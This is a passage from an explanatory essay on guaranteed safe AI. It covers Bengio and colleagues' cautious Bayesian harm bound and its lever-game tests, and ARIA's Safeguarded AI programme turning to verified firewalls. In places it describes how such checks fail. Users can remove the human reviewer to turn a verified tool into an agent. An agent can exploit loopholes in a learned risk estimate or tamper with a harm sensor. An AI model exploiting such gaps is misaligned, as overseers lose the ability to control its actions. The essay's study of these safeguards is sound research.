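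A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* dismissed useful, sound sets as unachievable but called runtime monitoring an excellent idea. The commenter added that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. That is true of an unconditional guarantee, but a guarantee proved relative to a world model depends on that model being good enough. A monitor checks part of that condition, so it is useful alongside the proof, and the protection then depends on both.

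### Making the world smaller

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by restricting where the system operates. A warehouse owner can fence people out and limit the forklifts' speed, which makes the environment less open-ended. Dalrymple and colleagues propose including the restriction in the proof, so that the specification also requires the system to stay where the model is known to be accurate.

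They list several tasks that need only simple models, such as building a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or AI hardware that works only in permitted locations. These tasks are useful but are a small part of what people want AI systems to do. Their longer list of examples also includes a medical agent that diagnoses disease and recommends treatment. Its world model would have to describe human physiology, so Dickson's objection applies again.

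Hatfield-Dodds doubts that restricted systems would stay restricted. He expects machine learning to outperform fully specified software at the tasks machine learning does best, which would give developers a reason to use the less predictable system. He also argues that a tool which only answers questions can easily be turned into an agent if someone repeatedly asks it for the best next action and automatically carries out the answer. The developers may have verified the tool on the assumption that a person reads each answer, but its users can remove that person.

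The boundary is also part of the environment model. If a visitor leaves the warehouse gate open, the proof no longer applies, as with the test network that someone had connected to the internet. Still, the main advantage of restricting the domain is that a closed gate is much easier to check than the behaviour of everyone in a city.

### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a way to act safely without knowing which model of the world is right. Their system would update the probabilities of many theories as data arrive, and check every action before an agent takes it.

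They explain the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. If the committee averages its members' predictions of harm, it may approve a dangerous action, because the correct member may be in the minority. If it uses the highest prediction instead, the true probability of harm cannot exceed that prediction.

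In practice some theories are much more plausible than others, and giving every theory a veto would prevent almost any action. Bengio and colleagues therefore rank the theories from most to least probable, given the data, and keep a theory only if

its probability ≥ α × (its probability + the total for all theories ranked above it).

Here α is a small number that the designers choose. The bound is then

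true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

It holds at every point in time with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × (probability of the true theory before any data).

Suppose three theories have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and predict that an action will cause harm with probabilities of 0.01 percent, 0.1 percent and 30 percent. The weighted average is about 0.3 percent, so a rule that allows risks of up to 1 percent would approve the action. If α is below 0.01, the third theory stays on the list, the bound is 30 percent, and the system rejects the action.

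The bound does not require independent observations from an unchanging source, so it can apply when the world changes or the system's own actions affect the data it receives, which is an advantage over a measured error rate. However, one of the theories must describe those changes correctly. If the true theory is missing from the list, its initial probability is zero, so no positive α satisfies the condition and there is no bound.

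Bengio and colleagues also prove that, with enough independent observations, the system need only consult the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed. If the true theory is not on the list, the probabilities move towards the listed theories that best match the distribution of the data, and these can still be wrong about harm. For example, ten theories of how the robot brakes might all match data from dry pavements without any of them accounting for ice.

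A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it usually gives the true theory a smaller initial probability. If that probability is one in a million and the designers want 95 percent confidence, α must be below one in 20 million, so even a theory that the data have made extremely improbable can block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested this trade-off in a small game. An agent pulls one of a machine's ten levers on each of up to 25 turns. The reward depends on the lever's features, which the agent knows, and on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, plus random noise. If the reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, so the true list is always among those it considers.

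Over 10,000 games, the method rejected almost every lever when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions but the agent earned little. When α was close to one, it rejected few levers and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values gave results similar to those from averaging over the theories. The theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005 for 95 percent confidence in this game, so the formal guarantee applies only when the method is very cautious.

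The allowed risk per turn also mattered. Even a check that used the true theory failed to prevent many explosions when it allowed a 10 percent risk on each turn, because 25 turns at that risk give a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

The method also has to learn what counts as harm, and the records of harm may be wrong. One theory may predict when harm occurs, while another predicts when a sensor records it. Both fit the data equally well while the sensor works, but if the sensor fails, the theory about the sensor will fit better. If α is small enough, both theories will probably stay on the list until the sensor fails. The system can therefore refuse to tamper with the sensor even the first time, if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

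Bengio and colleagues list the need for one completely correct theory among their open problems. They hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong. They also ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of risk, the same weakness that planners exploit in a learned world model.

### From power grids to firewalls

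A British programme has been trying to turn these ideas into working tools. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has backed it with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, succeeded him. The programme published version 2.0 of its thesis in May 2026.

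In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that the programme's original thesis, from early 2024, combined two aims. The first was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. The second was to use that success to help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a framework that verifies its outputs before anyone uses them.

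Ammann gives two reasons for the change. AI progressed faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from developing specialised machine learning to building tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers also began to look unlikely in the time available, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and chose cybersecurity as the first application area.

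In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive without a dedicated team. He also wanted results sooner, and information technology projects produce feedback faster. His leading example was a formally verified firewall to protect the connections that power grids and water systems use.

ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. This moves the programme towards problems that need a much smaller environment model. ARIA's stated reasons for the change do not include finding that open-ended environments are impossible to model, so the change is not evidence for Dickson's position.

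ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), makes this contrast by limiting the work to "pure cyber" attacks, which consist only of sending data to code that runs on hardware. It describes the ways such an attack can succeed as "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". The definition excludes tricking employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks of information. ARIA cites estimates that pure attacks account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost comes from attacks that also involve people or organisations.

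Even for the bounded part, ARIA does not rely on proofs alone. It warns in its call that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of threats may omit a line of attack, and that assumptions may fail in use. It therefore plans eight-week cycles in which teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team spends a week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The attackers can see the whole development process, which should help them look for whatever the builders left out.

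Ammann still wants to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices. Her plans include monitors that check whether new observations are consistent with the model of the environment. She expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. She suggests that verification of climate, epidemic and economic models may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof checker can establish that a model's parts do not contradict one another, but checking whether the model fits the world requires observations.
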